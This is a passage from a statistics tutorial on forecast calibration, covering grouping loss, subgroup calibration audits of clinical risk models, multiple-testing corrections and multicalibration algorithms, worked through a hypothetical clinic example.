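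For the marker-only forecaster, the variance of true risk is 0.015 among the 700 patients with a forecast of 15% and 0.045 among the 300 with a forecast of 65%. The grouping loss is 0.7 × 0.015 + 0.3 × 0.045 = 0.024, which is the difference between this forecaster's Brier score of 0.1575 and the best attainable score of 0.1335. The other calibrated forecasters compare as follows, including the odd one that gave 22% to the patients at highest risk:

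| Forecaster | Resolution | Grouping loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0.0765 | 0.0765 |
| Odd (22% and 48%) | 0.0144 | 0.0621 | 0.0765 |
| Age only | 0.04 | 0.0365 | 0.0765 |
| Marker only | 0.0525 | 0.024 | 0.0765 |
| True risk | 0.0765 | 0 | 0.0765 |

The variance of true risk over the whole population is always the sum of resolution, which is the part between score levels, and grouping loss, which is the part within them. The constant forecast has the largest possible grouping loss because it puts all patients at one level. The marker-only forecaster has less, but it still gives the same number to older and younger patients whose risks differ by 35 or 45 points. The uselessness of the constant forecast and the hidden errors in subgroups are thus the same problem, since both come from giving the same number to patients with different risks.

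Resolution can be computed from forecasts and outcomes alone, but the variance of true risk is known only in made-up examples. If one forecaster has 0.03 more resolution than another on the same cases, it has 0.03 less grouping loss, but we still don't know how much grouping loss either has.

Unlike the calibration error, grouping loss limits a calibrated forecaster's errors in subgroups. Dividing 0.024 by the older patients' share of 20% gives 0.12, and the square root of 0.12 is about 0.35, so the root-mean-square error of the marker-only forecasts for these patients can be at most 35 points. The actual figure is 30. For a group with 2% of the patients, the same division gives 1.2, which sets no limit because the mean squared error of a probability can't exceed 1.

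Recalibration cannot reduce grouping loss, because it changes the number attached to each score level but keeps the same cases together. Grouping loss may even rise if recalibration merges levels, as isotonic regression can. In the example of Dey and colleagues, a model that stated 90% confidence in every answer could improve its Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16 by stating 80% instead. No other single confidence value would lower the score further, and the stated confidence would still not distinguish the questions about minutes and hours from the others.

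### What grouping loss means for a decision

The harm from grouping loss depends on where the true risks lie relative to the threshold for acting. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) divides the loss from imperfect forecasts into a part that recalibration removes and a part due to grouping loss, which remains when decisions are based on the forecast alone.

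Among the 700 patients with a forecast of 15%, the 600 younger ones have a true risk of 10% and the 100 older ones have a true risk of 45%. As before, treatment always prevents a hospital stay and costs some fraction of one. If that fraction is 0.5, the clinic should treat neither group, because both risks are below 50%, so the grouping loss at this forecast level does no harm. If the fraction is 0.2, a clinic that sees only the forecast treats nobody and pays for 105 hospital stays. If it also knows the patients' ages, it treats the older ones for the cost of 20 stays and pays for 60 stays among the younger ones, for a total of 80, which is 25 less than when it ignores age.

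The same paper derives a lower bound on the avoidable loss from variation in true risk. If a calibrated forecast v is below the threshold t, and a hospital stay counts as a loss of 1, the avoidable loss per patient is at least the variance of true risk among patients given that forecast minus v(t − v). At a treatment cost of 0.2, this is 0.015 − 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.0075 per patient, or about 5 for all 700. At a cost of 0.4, the bound is negative, so the variance alone does not guarantee any loss, although the clinic still loses 5. Variation in risk is most likely to matter when the forecast is close to the threshold, because patients on both sides of the threshold then receive the same advice.

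### Estimating grouping loss

One can estimate grouping loss without observing true risks, by comparing the outcomes of different kinds of cases with the same forecast. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux do this in four steps:

1. Sort the cases into bins by forecast, as for a reliability diagram.
2. Within each bin, use the recorded features to divide the cases into regions. A decision tree chooses the regions by looking for splits that separate cases with different outcomes. It uses only half of the data.
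3. On the other half, compute the share of events in each region and how far these shares spread around the bin's overall share.
4. Subtract the spread that would arise by chance, and the spread that arises because a bin mixes cases with slightly different forecasts.

The result estimates a lower bound on the grouping loss, because it leaves out variation in true risk within the regions. For the marker-only forecaster, splitting each level by age captures all of the grouping loss, while splitting by the day of the week patients were born would capture almost none of it.

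Chance inflates the uncorrected spread, as it does measured resolution. If the 700 patients with a forecast of 15% were split at random into 70 groups of ten, the spread would be about 0.013, nearly as much as the 0.015 that comes from real differences between the age groups. In simulations with a known grouping loss, Perez-Lebel and colleagues found that the uncorrected estimate was much too high, while the corrected one was just below the true value if there were enough regions.

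They then tested 15 image classifiers on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of objects that the classifiers had learned to recognise mostly from photographs. Most of the classifiers had substantial grouping loss. After isotonic recalibration, ConvNeXt Tiny was calibrated overall but strongly overconfident about one part of the images and underconfident about the rest. The split seemed to separate more realistic images from less realistic ones. On the standard ImageNet test images, they found little or no grouping loss with the same method.

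Perez-Lebel and colleagues found the same contrast in BART, a language model they trained to recognise five topics of questions from Yahoo Answers. The model showed grouping loss on five other topics but no evidence of it on the original five. A calibration check on familiar data may therefore give little warning of grouping loss on unfamiliar data. The method gives only a lower bound, so there may also have been some undetected grouping loss on the original topics.

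*Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models* (Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan, 2026) introduces an estimator that converges to the full grouping loss as the amount of data grows. The estimator recalibrates the forecasts, then uses a decision tree to look for regions where the remaining errors are similar. A region may include cases with different forecasts, so the method needs less data than one that splits each bin separately. Melo and colleagues applied it to 27 open language models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, on prediction tasks from US census surveys. They found substantial grouping loss, but less in larger models. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, reduced the loss or left it about the same.

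For four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, Dey and colleagues trained a second predictor to judge, from a model's internal states and answer probabilities, whether its answer was right. They then replaced this predictor's output with the closest approximation that used only the model's confidence and never fell as confidence rose. On yes-or-no reading questions, this raised the Brier score by between 0.012 and 0.017 for all four models, so answers with the same confidence had recognisably different chances of being right. On a set of science questions, the rise was clear for only one of the four. Melo and colleagues found a trend with model size that suggests the strongest current models may have less grouping loss, but neither team tested those models.

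### Why the recorded features matter

Grouping loss depends on the recorded features because true risk does. If the clinic had recorded only the marker, the true risk of every patient with the marker would be 65% by definition, and the marker-only forecaster would state the true risk for everyone. Its grouping loss would be zero, and its whole Brier score of 0.1575 would count as irreducible. Recording age moves 0.024 of that score from irreducible loss to grouping loss, without changing any forecast or outcome.

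Recording more features could also give a grouping loss to the forecaster who knows the true risk given age and marker. Suppose a second blood test divides the 200 younger patients with the marker into 100 with a risk of 20% and 100 with a risk of 80%. The forecast of 50% is then 30 percentage points from the true risk for all of them, so this forecaster has a grouping loss of 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.018. The best attainable Brier score falls from 0.1335 to 0.1155. If the recorded features determined exactly who goes to hospital, a calibrated forecaster's entire Brier score would be grouping loss.

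The same is true of the language model that confuses minutes with hours. Dey and colleagues count the remaining 0.16 as grouping loss if the recorded features identify the questions that cause this mistake. Otherwise, every answer has a true error risk of 20% and the 0.16 is noise.

An estimate of grouping loss therefore includes only the differences that can be found with the chosen features. Perez-Lebel and colleagues looked for regions in each network's last internal layer, so they could not find differences between images that the network represents in the same way there. If the clinic had never recorded age, older patients would still go to hospital 30 percentage points more often than the marker-only forecasts predict, but nobody could discover this from the clinic's records.

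## Testing calibration in subgroups

Anyone with a record of forecasts, outcomes and ages could find the marker-only forecaster's errors by checking calibration separately for older and younger patients. The calculation is the same as for a whole population. Subgroups are harder to test mainly because they are smaller and there are many of them.

### Steps in a subgroup test

Suppose the clinic wants to know whether a forecaster is calibrated for the kinds of patients it cares about. It could proceed as follows:

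1. List the groups before looking at any outcomes, for example by age, sex and previous illness.
2. Add intersections, such as older women with diabetes.
3. Collect cases that played no part in building the forecaster.
4. Draw a reliability diagram for each group, with fewer bins for smaller groups.
5. For each group, report the number of cases, the gap between forecast and observed frequency, and a 95% interval for the gap. Also list the groups that had too few cases to test.

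In *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets*, Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2016) advise researchers to specify in advance why a model might do better in some settings than in others. People who search freely through the data will find differences that are due to chance.

The marker-only forecast of 15% was 30 points too low for 100 older patients (interval about 20 to 40) and 5 points too high for 600 younger ones (interval about 3 to 7). Neither interval includes zero, so the clinic could be fairly sure of both errors. The diagram matters as well as the average gap, because errors at low and high forecasts can cancel in a group's average, as they can in a population's.

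Intersections matter because a forecaster can pass every test on a single feature and still be wrong for every combination. Suppose 400 patients all receive a forecast of 30%, with 100 patients in each of these four groups:

| | Younger | Older | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who go to hospital | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 60 of 200 |
| Men who go to hospital | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 60 of 200 |
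| Both sexes | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 120 of 400 |

The forecast is exactly right for women, men, younger patients and older patients, but it is 10 points off in each of the four combinations of sex and age group.

Nobody can test all intersections when there are many features. Ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 combinations, or 59,048 groups if a group may leave some features unspecified. Most of these groups would be tiny. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) looks for patients for whom clinical models give conflicting predictions. Its strongest well-supported signal was in a broad group with cardiac diagnoses, and the results for smaller cardiac intersections were less certain.

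### How many cases a group needs

If 50 cases have forecasts near 0.30 and the forecasts are right, the observed share has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50), or about 0.065. Any observed share between about 17% and 43% is compatible with correct forecasts. Estimating the gap between the forecast and the true share to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 1.96² × 0.21 / 0.05², or 320 cases. Estimating it to within 2.5 points takes four times as many. These numbers are for a single score level, so a full reliability diagram needs several times more.

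Even 320 cases are not enough to detect a 5-point error reliably. If the forecasts are 5 points off, the interval will exclude zero only about half the time. Detecting the error 80% of the time requires about 660 cases.

For rare events, the number of events matters more than the number of cases. If 1,000 patients each have a 1% risk, we expect 10 events but could easily see anywhere from 4 to 16. Riley and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 100 events for testing a medical model on new data, and a later proposal of 200 for assessing calibration. Of 78 such tests published in 2010, 46% had fewer than 100 events across all patients, and a subgroup would typically have even fewer.

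A small group may have a calibration problem even if its gap is not statistically significant. *KAISEN* (2026), a procedure for auditing clinical risk models, flags groups below a minimum size instead of testing them, and warns that an underpowered estimate is not evidence that no disparity exists. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, suggest reporting which errors the interval rules out. An interval from −1 to +2 points rules out average errors larger than 2 points. An interval from −10 to +12 points also includes zero, but it is too wide to give the clinic much information.

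Modenesi and colleagues decide which groups are large enough without looking at the outcomes. For yes-or-no events, a group must have at least 100 cases, and its forecasts must imply at least ten events and ten non-events. When patients come from many hospitals, no single hospital may contribute more than 20% of a group, because an apparent error in the group might otherwise be a peculiarity of one hospital.

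### False alarms

If a forecaster is perfectly calibrated in every group, a hundred tests at the 5% level still produce about five false alarms. If the tests are also independent, the chance of at least one is over 99%. Riley and colleagues measured how well the heart-risk model QRISK2 ranked patients in each of 364 British general practices, and marked the practices that fell outside a 95% range. About 18 would fall outside it by chance alone. They treat such a practice as worth a closer look, not as proof that the model fails there.

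The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 100 tests, a gap counts as significant only if chance would produce one at least as large less than 0.05% of the time. The correction also widens the confidence intervals. Each must extend 3.5 standard errors either way instead of 2, so estimating a gap to within 5 points takes about 1,020 cases instead of 320.

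The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary if the groups overlap, because the same patients then contribute to several tests. An alternative is to simulate many records in which all the forecasts are right, and note the largest gap in any group of each record, measured in standard errors. A gap in the real record counts only if it exceeds 95% of these simulated maxima. Modenesi and colleagues use a related method that keeps patients from the same hospital together, since their outcomes may be correlated. However, in error-free simulations with 150 hospital-like units of unequal size, their test for average errors gave a false alarm 9% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

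Another approach allows some false alarms but limits their expected share among the flagged groups. *KAISEN* uses this kind of correction only when it compares error rates between groups. It reports each group's calibration without a formal test.

Chance also inflates the largest difference between groups. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, predicted how 4,591 American adults expected AI to affect them. For each person, their method gave a set of answers meant to include the real one 90% of the time. They divided people into 12 groups by race and education and repeated the experiment with 100 random splits of the data. Within a single split, the success rates of the best and worst groups differed by 13.5 points on average. But when they averaged each group's rate over all the splits, the rates ranged from 86.7% to 92.3%, a difference of 5.6 points.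 More than half of the gap in a typical split therefore came from small samples.

### A single number for many groups

A forecaster is multicalibrated if it is approximately calibrated within every member of a stated collection of subgroups, which may overlap. Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, propose a single number for how far a forecaster falls short of this. The calculation has three steps:

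1. For each group, compute the running total described earlier under cumulative differences, and call the distance between its highest and lowest points D.
2. For each group, calculate the noise σ, the standard deviation that the final total would have if all the forecasts were right.
3. Find the group with the largest ratio D/σ, and multiply that ratio by the σ of the whole population.

The result is the multicalibration error. For the marker-only forecaster, judging by the totals at the end of each score level, the values are:

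| Group | Patients | D | σ | D/σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 0 | 0.0126 | 0 |
| Younger | 800 | 0.075 | 0.0138 | 5.4 |
| Older | 200 | 0.30 | 0.0298 | 10.1 |

The older patients have the largest ratio, so the multicalibration error is 10.1 × 0.0126, or about 0.13. The ordinary measure for the whole population is zero.

The largest D would mostly reflect noise, though it would be simpler to report. In a group of ten patients with a correct forecast of 30%, D is typically about 0.2 by chance. If the collection includes hundreds of such groups, at least one will almost certainly have a very large D.

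Guy and colleagues demonstrated this with a survey of 134,094 Californian households, in which a model predicted whether each household had a tablet computer. They generated up to 1,000 groups at random. To make a group, a program picks a feature, splits the households at its median value, keeps one of the two parts, and repeats this until too few households remain. Every group along the way joins the collection. They then measured the model before and after isotonic regression:

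| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| D for all households | 0.057 | 0.004 |
| Multicalibration error | 0.057 | 0.017 |
| Largest D in any group | 0.41 | 0.53 |

The largest D rose although the model had clearly improved. Chance alone would produce about half of the first value and a third of the second. The multicalibration error fell, but not as far as the error for all households. After the correction, the overall error was no larger than expected by chance, but the worst group's D was still about six times its σ, which is too large to be due to chance even among 1,000 groups.

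Weighting by noise plays down large errors in small groups. Suppose the 20 kidney patients from the earlier example all receive forecasts of 30%, which are 30 points too low. Their D is 0.30, the same as the older patients', but their σ is 0.10, so they would contribute only 0.04 to the multicalibration error. Guy and colleagues acknowledge that the measure emphasizes the whole population first, and small groups only once the large ones are well calibrated.

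D measures the size of an error, while D/σ measures the strength of the evidence for it. With forecasts of 30%, a D/σ of five could come from a 5-point error among 2,100 patients or a 30-point error among 58. Both count equally toward the multicalibration error, although the forecasts for the smaller group are six times as far off. Someone deciding whether to use a forecaster for a particular group needs that group's D and its interval as well as the overall score.

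### Which groups to test

Testing naturally starts with groups that people already have reason to worry about. Riley and colleagues note that TRIPOD, a guideline for reporting medical prediction models, asks researchers to evaluate performance by key variables such as age and sex. But the errors may be in other groups. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) tested ranges that predict the course of Alzheimer's disease. On average, the ranges contained the true value as often as promised in groups defined by sex, age, education and race. In groups at high clinical risk, they fell short by an average of 6.1 percentage points, and an audit limited to demographic groups could have missed most of that shortfall.

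A computer can also search for groups with large errors, but it can find apparent errors even when the forecasts are correct. Suppose 1,000 patients all have a true risk of 30% and receive a forecast of 30%. If someone divides them at random into 20 groups of 50, the observed rate in the worst group will typically differ from the forecast by about 14 percentage points. That gap looks significant to anyone who doesn't know it was the largest of 20. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, warn that using the same data to find and evaluate groups can overstate the evidence, and that small groups are especially easy to discover by chance.

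One solution is to find the groups in one part of the data and test them in another. Modenesi and colleagues use 30% of the data to form groups, another 30% to test them, and the rest to build models. They form groups with a random forest trained to predict the outcome. Two patients count as similar if many of the forest's trees sort them into the same final branch, so the groups contain patients who are alike in the features that predict the outcome. They also use a simpler grouping to detect errors that vary with one strong predictor.

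One test of the method added known errors to simulated forecasts. In 12 of 15 scenarios with small errors, the method located the affected cases better than every alternative tested. It did worse when the errors depended on a feature unrelated to the outcome, because it makes little use of such features when forming groups. In those scenarios, a direct search of the model's errors worked better, but the groups it finds are specific to one model.

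*On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking* (Dominique, Lam and colleagues, 2025) applies a search of this kind to the model that won a 2020 competition for detecting skin cancer in images. Additional models use part of the data to learn where the forecasts seem too high or too low, and the test then checks whether outcomes in the rest of the data deviate in the predicted direction. The test rejected calibration on 10,982 images from the competition and on 603 images from another collection. Apart from the forecast itself, age was the feature most closely connected with the errors.

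The result is strong evidence that errors exist, but it gives little information about their size. Dominique and colleagues set the tolerance to zero, so any error would count, including one that affects all patients equally. On the competition images, the test statistic was 127 for overestimated risk and 8 for underestimated risk, but the team attributes the difference to the number of images in each calculation. A doctor could not tell from these results whether forecasts for older patients are off by one percentage point or by twenty.

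### Every group that a rule can select

The idea of checking forecasts on many subsets is much older than machine learning. In 1919 the mathematician Richard von Mises proposed defining probability through long sequences of outcomes. If the probability of heads is one half, heads must come up half the time in the whole sequence of tosses and in every subsequence that someone could select without knowing the outcomes in advance. Examples are every third toss, or every toss that follows two heads. If a rule could pick out tosses with more heads, a gambler could use it to win.

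The rules must be restricted, because no sequence would pass if a rule could select only the tosses that came up heads. In 1940 the logician Alonzo Church made the idea precise by allowing only rules that a computer could follow.

Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, proposed that a forecaster should be calibrated on every subsequence of days that a computable rule can select from information available before the outcome. This is far stronger than ordinary calibration, which allows two forecasters to keep giving different forecasts for the next day indefinitely. Two computable forecasters who both meet Dawid's requirement must eventually agree.

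To prove this, suppose one forecaster's probability of rain keeps exceeding the other's by at least 10 points. A computer can calculate both forecasts in advance, so it can select the days when this happens. In the long run, the share of those days with rain would have to match each forecaster's average forecast. That is impossible, because the two averages differ by at least 10 points.

Dawid's requirement concerns infinite sequences, so no finite record can show that a forecaster meets it. A real test can check only a limited number of groups, but the theorem suggests a useful one. If two forecasters both seem calibrated but disagree about many patients, the clinic can test them on the patients for whom the first forecaster's probability is much higher than the second's. At least one of the forecasters must be wrong on average for those patients.

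### Why nobody can test the forecast for a single patient

Dividing the population into ever smaller groups cannot establish calibration for each patient, because each patient has only one outcome. In a group of one with a forecast of 30%, the standard error of the observed rate is 46 percentage points.

Observing many patients doesn't solve this problem. Imagine a population in which everyone has a 30% risk of going to hospital, and another in which 30% of people are certain to go and the others are certain not to. A forecast of 30% is right for everyone in the first population and wrong for everyone in the second. But if the clinic draws 100 patients at random from either population, the number who go to hospital has the same distribution, so the outcomes alone cannot show which population the patients came from.

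A blood test that separated the two kinds of patients would let us see the difference, but only by comparing the two groups' averages. Dominique and colleagues used the test that Feng and colleagues published in 2023. It defines calibration for each patient, but in practice it can detect only errors that enough similar patients share for another model to learn the pattern. Any statement about an individual's risk therefore assumes that similar patients have similar risks, and depends on a choice of which similarities matter.

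### Audits of heart-risk models

Medical researchers often summarise calibration with the expected-to-observed ratio, which divides the number of events the forecasts imply by the number that happened. A ratio above 1 means the forecasts are too high on average.

Riley and colleagues describe a test of QRISK2 and the Framingham score, another ten-year heart-risk model, on 1.1 million British women aged 35 to 74. The overall ratio was 1.03 for Framingham and 1.01 for QRISK2, so the two looked about equally good. But when the women were divided into eight age groups, the Framingham forecasts were too high at ages 40 to 64 and too low at ages 70 to 74, while QRISK2 was accurate at all ages. The ordinary calibration plot for all the women together had not shown this difference.

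The American Heart Association's newer PREVENT equations do not use race as a predictor. In *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander*, Au, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested them on 542,848 patients of a health system in Southern California. The ratio of predicted to observed risk was 0.84 for White patients and 1.18 for Asian patients. Among the Asian ethnic groups, it ranged from 1.04 to 1.39. About a quarter of the Asian patients had not stated their ethnicity, so the ratios for these narrower groups exclude many people.

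Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, tested the same equations on 361,778 patients in Northern California. They reported a calibration slope, which comes from fitting a line to observed risk against predicted risk. A slope of 0.73 means that when the forecast rises by 10 points, the observed risk rises by only 7.3. Some of their results for all cardiovascular disease were:

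| Group | Patients | Events | Slope (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 193,337 | 15,274 | 1.18 (1.11 to 1.25) |
| Black | 12,134 | 1,092 | 1.16 (1.09 to 1.23) |
| Hispanic | 40,897 | 2,249 | 1.02 (0.94 to 1.10) |
| Puerto Rican | 861 | 44 | 0.95 (0.54 to 1.36) |
| Asian | 81,424 | 2,606 | 0.84 (0.78 to 0.90) |
| Asian Indian | 25,182 | 579 | 0.99 (0.90 to 1.08) |
| Chinese | 24,313 | 729 | 0.73 (0.67 to 0.80) |
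| Not recorded | 22,386 | 604 | 0.71 (0.66 to 0.75) |

Asian Indian and Chinese patients have very different slopes, which the single slope for Asian patients doesn't show. The slope for Puerto Rican patients is close to 1, but it is based on only 44 events, so the forecasts could still be much too high or much too low. Patients whose race and ethnicity were not recorded have the lowest slope, and an audit by race could easily leave them out.

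Both audits suggest that PREVENT underestimates risk for White patients and overestimates it for Asian patients, but their conclusions differ. Yan and colleagues conclude that the equations predicted events accurately across diverse Asian and Hispanic populations. Au and colleagues also call the overall calibration good, but see a need for models tailored to particular groups. How large an error is acceptable depends on the decision, so it can't be determined from the ratio or the slope. A 39% overestimate changes treatment for a patient near the threshold for medication, but not for one whose risk is very low either way.

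### Audits across hospitals and studies

Subgroups can also be places. Riley and colleagues report a test of a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg, in 12 studies with 10,014 patients. The ratio of expected to observed cases averaged 1.02, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 to 1.32. But the ratio varied so much between studies that the 95% prediction interval, the range expected to contain the ratio in a new population, went from 0.38 to 2.72. At the lower end, the model would predict 38 cases for every 100 that occur, and at the upper end 272. A hospital adopting the model could therefore infer very little from the good average about how accurate the predictions would be for its own patients.

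Modenesi and colleagues audited APACHE IVa, a score that predicts whether patients in intensive care will die in hospital. On 20,923 stays at 40 American hospitals, it predicted a death rate of 11.0%, while 8.1% of patients died. Their search divided most of the stays into three groups that were large enough to test:

| Group | Predicted | Observed | Gap in points (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly ventilated | 21.2% | 16.9% | 4.3 (0.03 to 8.5) |
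| Moderate risk | 5.7% | 5.4% | 0.2 (−1.7 to 2.2) |
| Low risk | 5.4% | 2.4% | 3.0 (1.9 to 4.2) |

Lowering all the forecasts to fix the overall error would probably make them too low for patients at moderate risk. The error for ventilated patients is less certain because it would not be significant at the stricter level that the simulations suggest for patients clustered in hospitals. A fourth group, neurological patients, could not be tested because one hospital contributed more than 20% of them. A newer model, which Modenesi and colleagues built from other hospitals' data, had no detectable error in any of the three groups.

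They also audited two chest X-ray classifiers that estimate the probability of fluid around the lungs. Neither had a detectable overall error after recalibration. But both classifiers' forecasts were 23 to 28 points too low in a group with 3% of the images, and 5 to 8 points too high in another group made up almost entirely of images taken from the front.

### Errors shared by everyone, and audits that found little

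Some models' calibration errors are visible without checking subgroups. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* (Liou, Scott and colleagues, 2024) examined a model that five New York hospitals used to decide which patients a dietitian should see. The study compared the model's forecasts with dietitians' diagnoses for about 50,000 patients. The average gap was 24 points for women and 15 for men, and 20 points for White patients and 17 for Black patients. These differences were significant at a threshold of 0.001, which allowed for the number of tests.

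However, the forecasts were far too high in all four groups, with an average gap of 19 points overall, so an ordinary calibration check would have exposed the problem. Applying the same correction to everyone reduced the average gap to 1 or 2 points in each group when tested on later patients. Comparing only how well the model ranked Black and White patients would have shown no significant difference.

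In *High dimensional predictions of suicide risk in 4.2 million US Veterans*, Dhaubhadel, Ganguly and colleagues (2024) found good calibration in nearly all the groups they examined, including those defined by age, sex, race and mental health diagnosis. The main exception was a model that predicted suicide, attempted suicide or overdose. Its forecasts of about 30% were some 10 percentage points too low among veterans who seldom used health care. The researchers judged calibration from plots with a logarithmic scale, on which moderate errors at high risks are hard to see. Their result still fits Hansen and colleagues' (2024) finding that models with good overall calibration are often close to calibrated in subgroups.

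### Two reasons why groups can differ

An audit may find larger errors for one group of patients than for another for two reasons. The forecaster may be wrong for a certain kind of patient, regardless of group, and one group may contain more of these patients. Or it may treat otherwise similar patients differently depending on their group. Comparing group averages cannot distinguish between these explanations.

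Modenesi and colleagues separated patients into groups in synthetic data based on a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. They converted the algorithm's score into a prediction of how many chronic illnesses each patient had. The average prediction was 1.35 illnesses, close to the actual average of 1.36. But predictions averaged 0.78 too low for a group of patients with high blood pressure and many earlier illnesses, and between 0.19 and 0.72 too high in the four healthier groups.

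This sickest group included 49% of Black patients' records but only 33% of White patients', so the underestimate affected Black patients more often. Within the group, the underestimate was also larger for Black patients, by 0.61 illnesses. Both explanations were therefore partly right. Correcting the predictions for the sickest patients as a whole would help with the first problem but leave the second. The original algorithm predicted costs and was approximately calibrated for them across racial groups, so the audit could find these errors only because the data recorded illness.

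## Correcting forecasts for many subgroups

A clinic that finds errors in subgroups can recalibrate the forecasts for each group separately. A marker-only forecast of 15% would become 45% for older patients and 10% for younger ones, and a forecast of 65% would become 95% for older patients and 50% for younger ones. This works if the groups don't overlap and each group has enough patients at every score level to estimate the new forecast.

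Most patients belong to several groups, though, so correcting the forecasts for one group can undo the correction for another. Suppose the clinic starts from the constant forecast of 30% and wants the average forecast to be right both for older patients and for patients with the marker. Since 70% of older patients go to hospital, it raises their forecasts by 40 points. The 300 patients with the marker now have an average forecast of 43.3%, but 65% of them go to hospital, so the clinic raises their forecasts by 21.7 points. A hundred of these patients are also older, so the average forecast for older patients rises to 80.8%, which is 10.8 points too high.

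One approach is to divide the patients into cells that don't overlap, such as older patients with the marker, and forecast each cell's observed frequency. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) points out that this works for a small, fixed collection of groups. But 20 overlapping groups can produce 2^20 cells, over a million, and most would contain one patient or none. Sometimes nobody can list the groups. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, gives the example of all groups that a small decision tree could define using the patients' features.

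The clinic could also keep correcting the two groups in turn, first the older patients and then the patients with the marker. Each full round reduces the errors in the group averages to one-sixth of their previous size, so both averages are soon right, but forecasts within the groups are still wrong. Older patients end up with a forecast of 57% if they lack the marker and 83% if they have it. These average to the correct 70%, but the true risks are 45% and 95%. To find such errors, the clinic has to check each score level within each group.

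### What multicalibration requires

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, turned this check into a formal requirement called multicalibration. They had in mind a lender who gives everyone in a disadvantaged community the same low probability of repaying a loan. If that probability equals the community's average repayment rate, the forecasts are calibrated for the community, but the lender still turns away members who would have repaid.

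Their definition has a tolerance α, a collection of groups, and a minimum group size γ, which is a share of the whole population. A forecaster is α-calibrated on a group if, after setting aside at most a share α of its members, the remaining members with any given forecast v satisfy

|v − average true risk| ≤ α.

A forecaster is α-multicalibrated if it is α-calibrated on every group in the collection. For example, with α = 0.05 and γ = 0.10, the clinic would consider only groups of at least 100 patients. Within each group, the forecasts could be off by at most 5 percentage points at every score level, except at levels that together contain at most 5% of the group. The definition allows this exception because some score levels contain only a few cases.

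The tolerance applies to the average gap per patient, so the same limit applies to small and large groups. The two 2026 papers on sample complexity instead weight each gap by the share of the whole population it affects. The 30-point error for the 20 kidney patients then counts as 0.006, which a tolerance of 0.01 would allow.

### Finding a gap and shifting the forecasts

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also gave an algorithm for reaching multicalibration. It can start from any forecaster:

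1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into narrow intervals of width λ, which serve as score levels.
2. Go through every group and every score level within it, skipping levels that contain too small a share of the group.
3. Compare the average forecast with the observed frequency. If the gap is too large, shift all the forecasts at that level in that group by the gap. Cut off any forecast that would fall below 0 or rise above 1.
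4. Repeat until no large gap remains, then give all cases in each interval their average forecast.

Since one correction can spoil another, it isn't obvious that this ever ends. The proof that it does tracks the squared distance between the forecast p and the true risk r. Suppose the forecasts at some level in some group are too low by d on average. Shifting each of them up by d reduces a case's squared distance by

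(r − p)² − (r − p − d)² = 2d(r − p) − d².

The average of r − p over these cases is d, so the average reduction is 2d² − d² = d². If these cases make up a share m of the population, the expected Brier score falls by m·d². The same holds if the forecasts are too high, and limiting the forecasts to between 0 and 1 can only bring them closer to the true risk.

Each correction reduces the mean squared distance between the forecasts and the true risk, which starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0. If every correction reduces it by at least some fixed amount, the number of corrections is therefore limited, regardless of how many groups there are or how much they overlap. In the original analysis, the number is at most of order 1/(α³λγ). That would be 100,000 if all three parameters are 0.1, but far fewer corrections are usually needed. The marker-only forecaster's mean squared distance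 from the true risk is just 0.024. If the clinic corrects only gaps of at least 5 points that affect at least 10% of patients, each correction reduces that distance by at least 0.00025, so there can be at most 96.

In fact the clinic needs four:

| Forecasts corrected | Share m | Gap d | Saving m·d² | Brier score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, 0.15 to 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.0090 | 0.1485 |
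| Older, 0.65 to 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.0090 | 0.1395 |
| Younger, 0.15 to 0.10 | 0.6 | −0.05 | 0.0015 | 0.1380 |
| Younger, 0.65 to 0.50 | 0.2 | −0.15 | 0.0045 | 0.1335 |

The Brier score falls from 0.1575 to 0.1335, the lowest possible using age and marker. With a tolerance of 10 points, the clinic would skip the third correction and stop at a score of 0.135.

The overall calibration error (ECE) rises from zero to 0.06 over the first two corrections because they remove the older patients' errors, which had offset the younger patients' errors. Someone tracking only the ECE would have stopped the clinic after the first correction, before the last two brought the ECE back to zero.

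Because each correction lowers the expected squared error, multicalibration reduces accuracy very little, if at all. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that correcting any forecaster raises its expected squared error by at most 6α, a margin that allows for rounding and estimation. They also show that forecasts become more accurate when the corrections change them a lot. The proof assumes good estimates of the gaps, which often can't be obtained from real records.

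### When a correction does more harm than good

The clinic can only estimate a gap. If its estimate is off by e, the same algebra shows that the correction reduces total squared error by m(d² − e²), so it helps only if the error in the estimate is smaller than the gap. When the estimate comes from n patients with a true risk r, the average of e² is r(1 − r)/n. With a risk of 30% and a true gap of 5 percentage points, the clinic needs more than 0.21/0.0025 = 84 patients for the correction to help on average.

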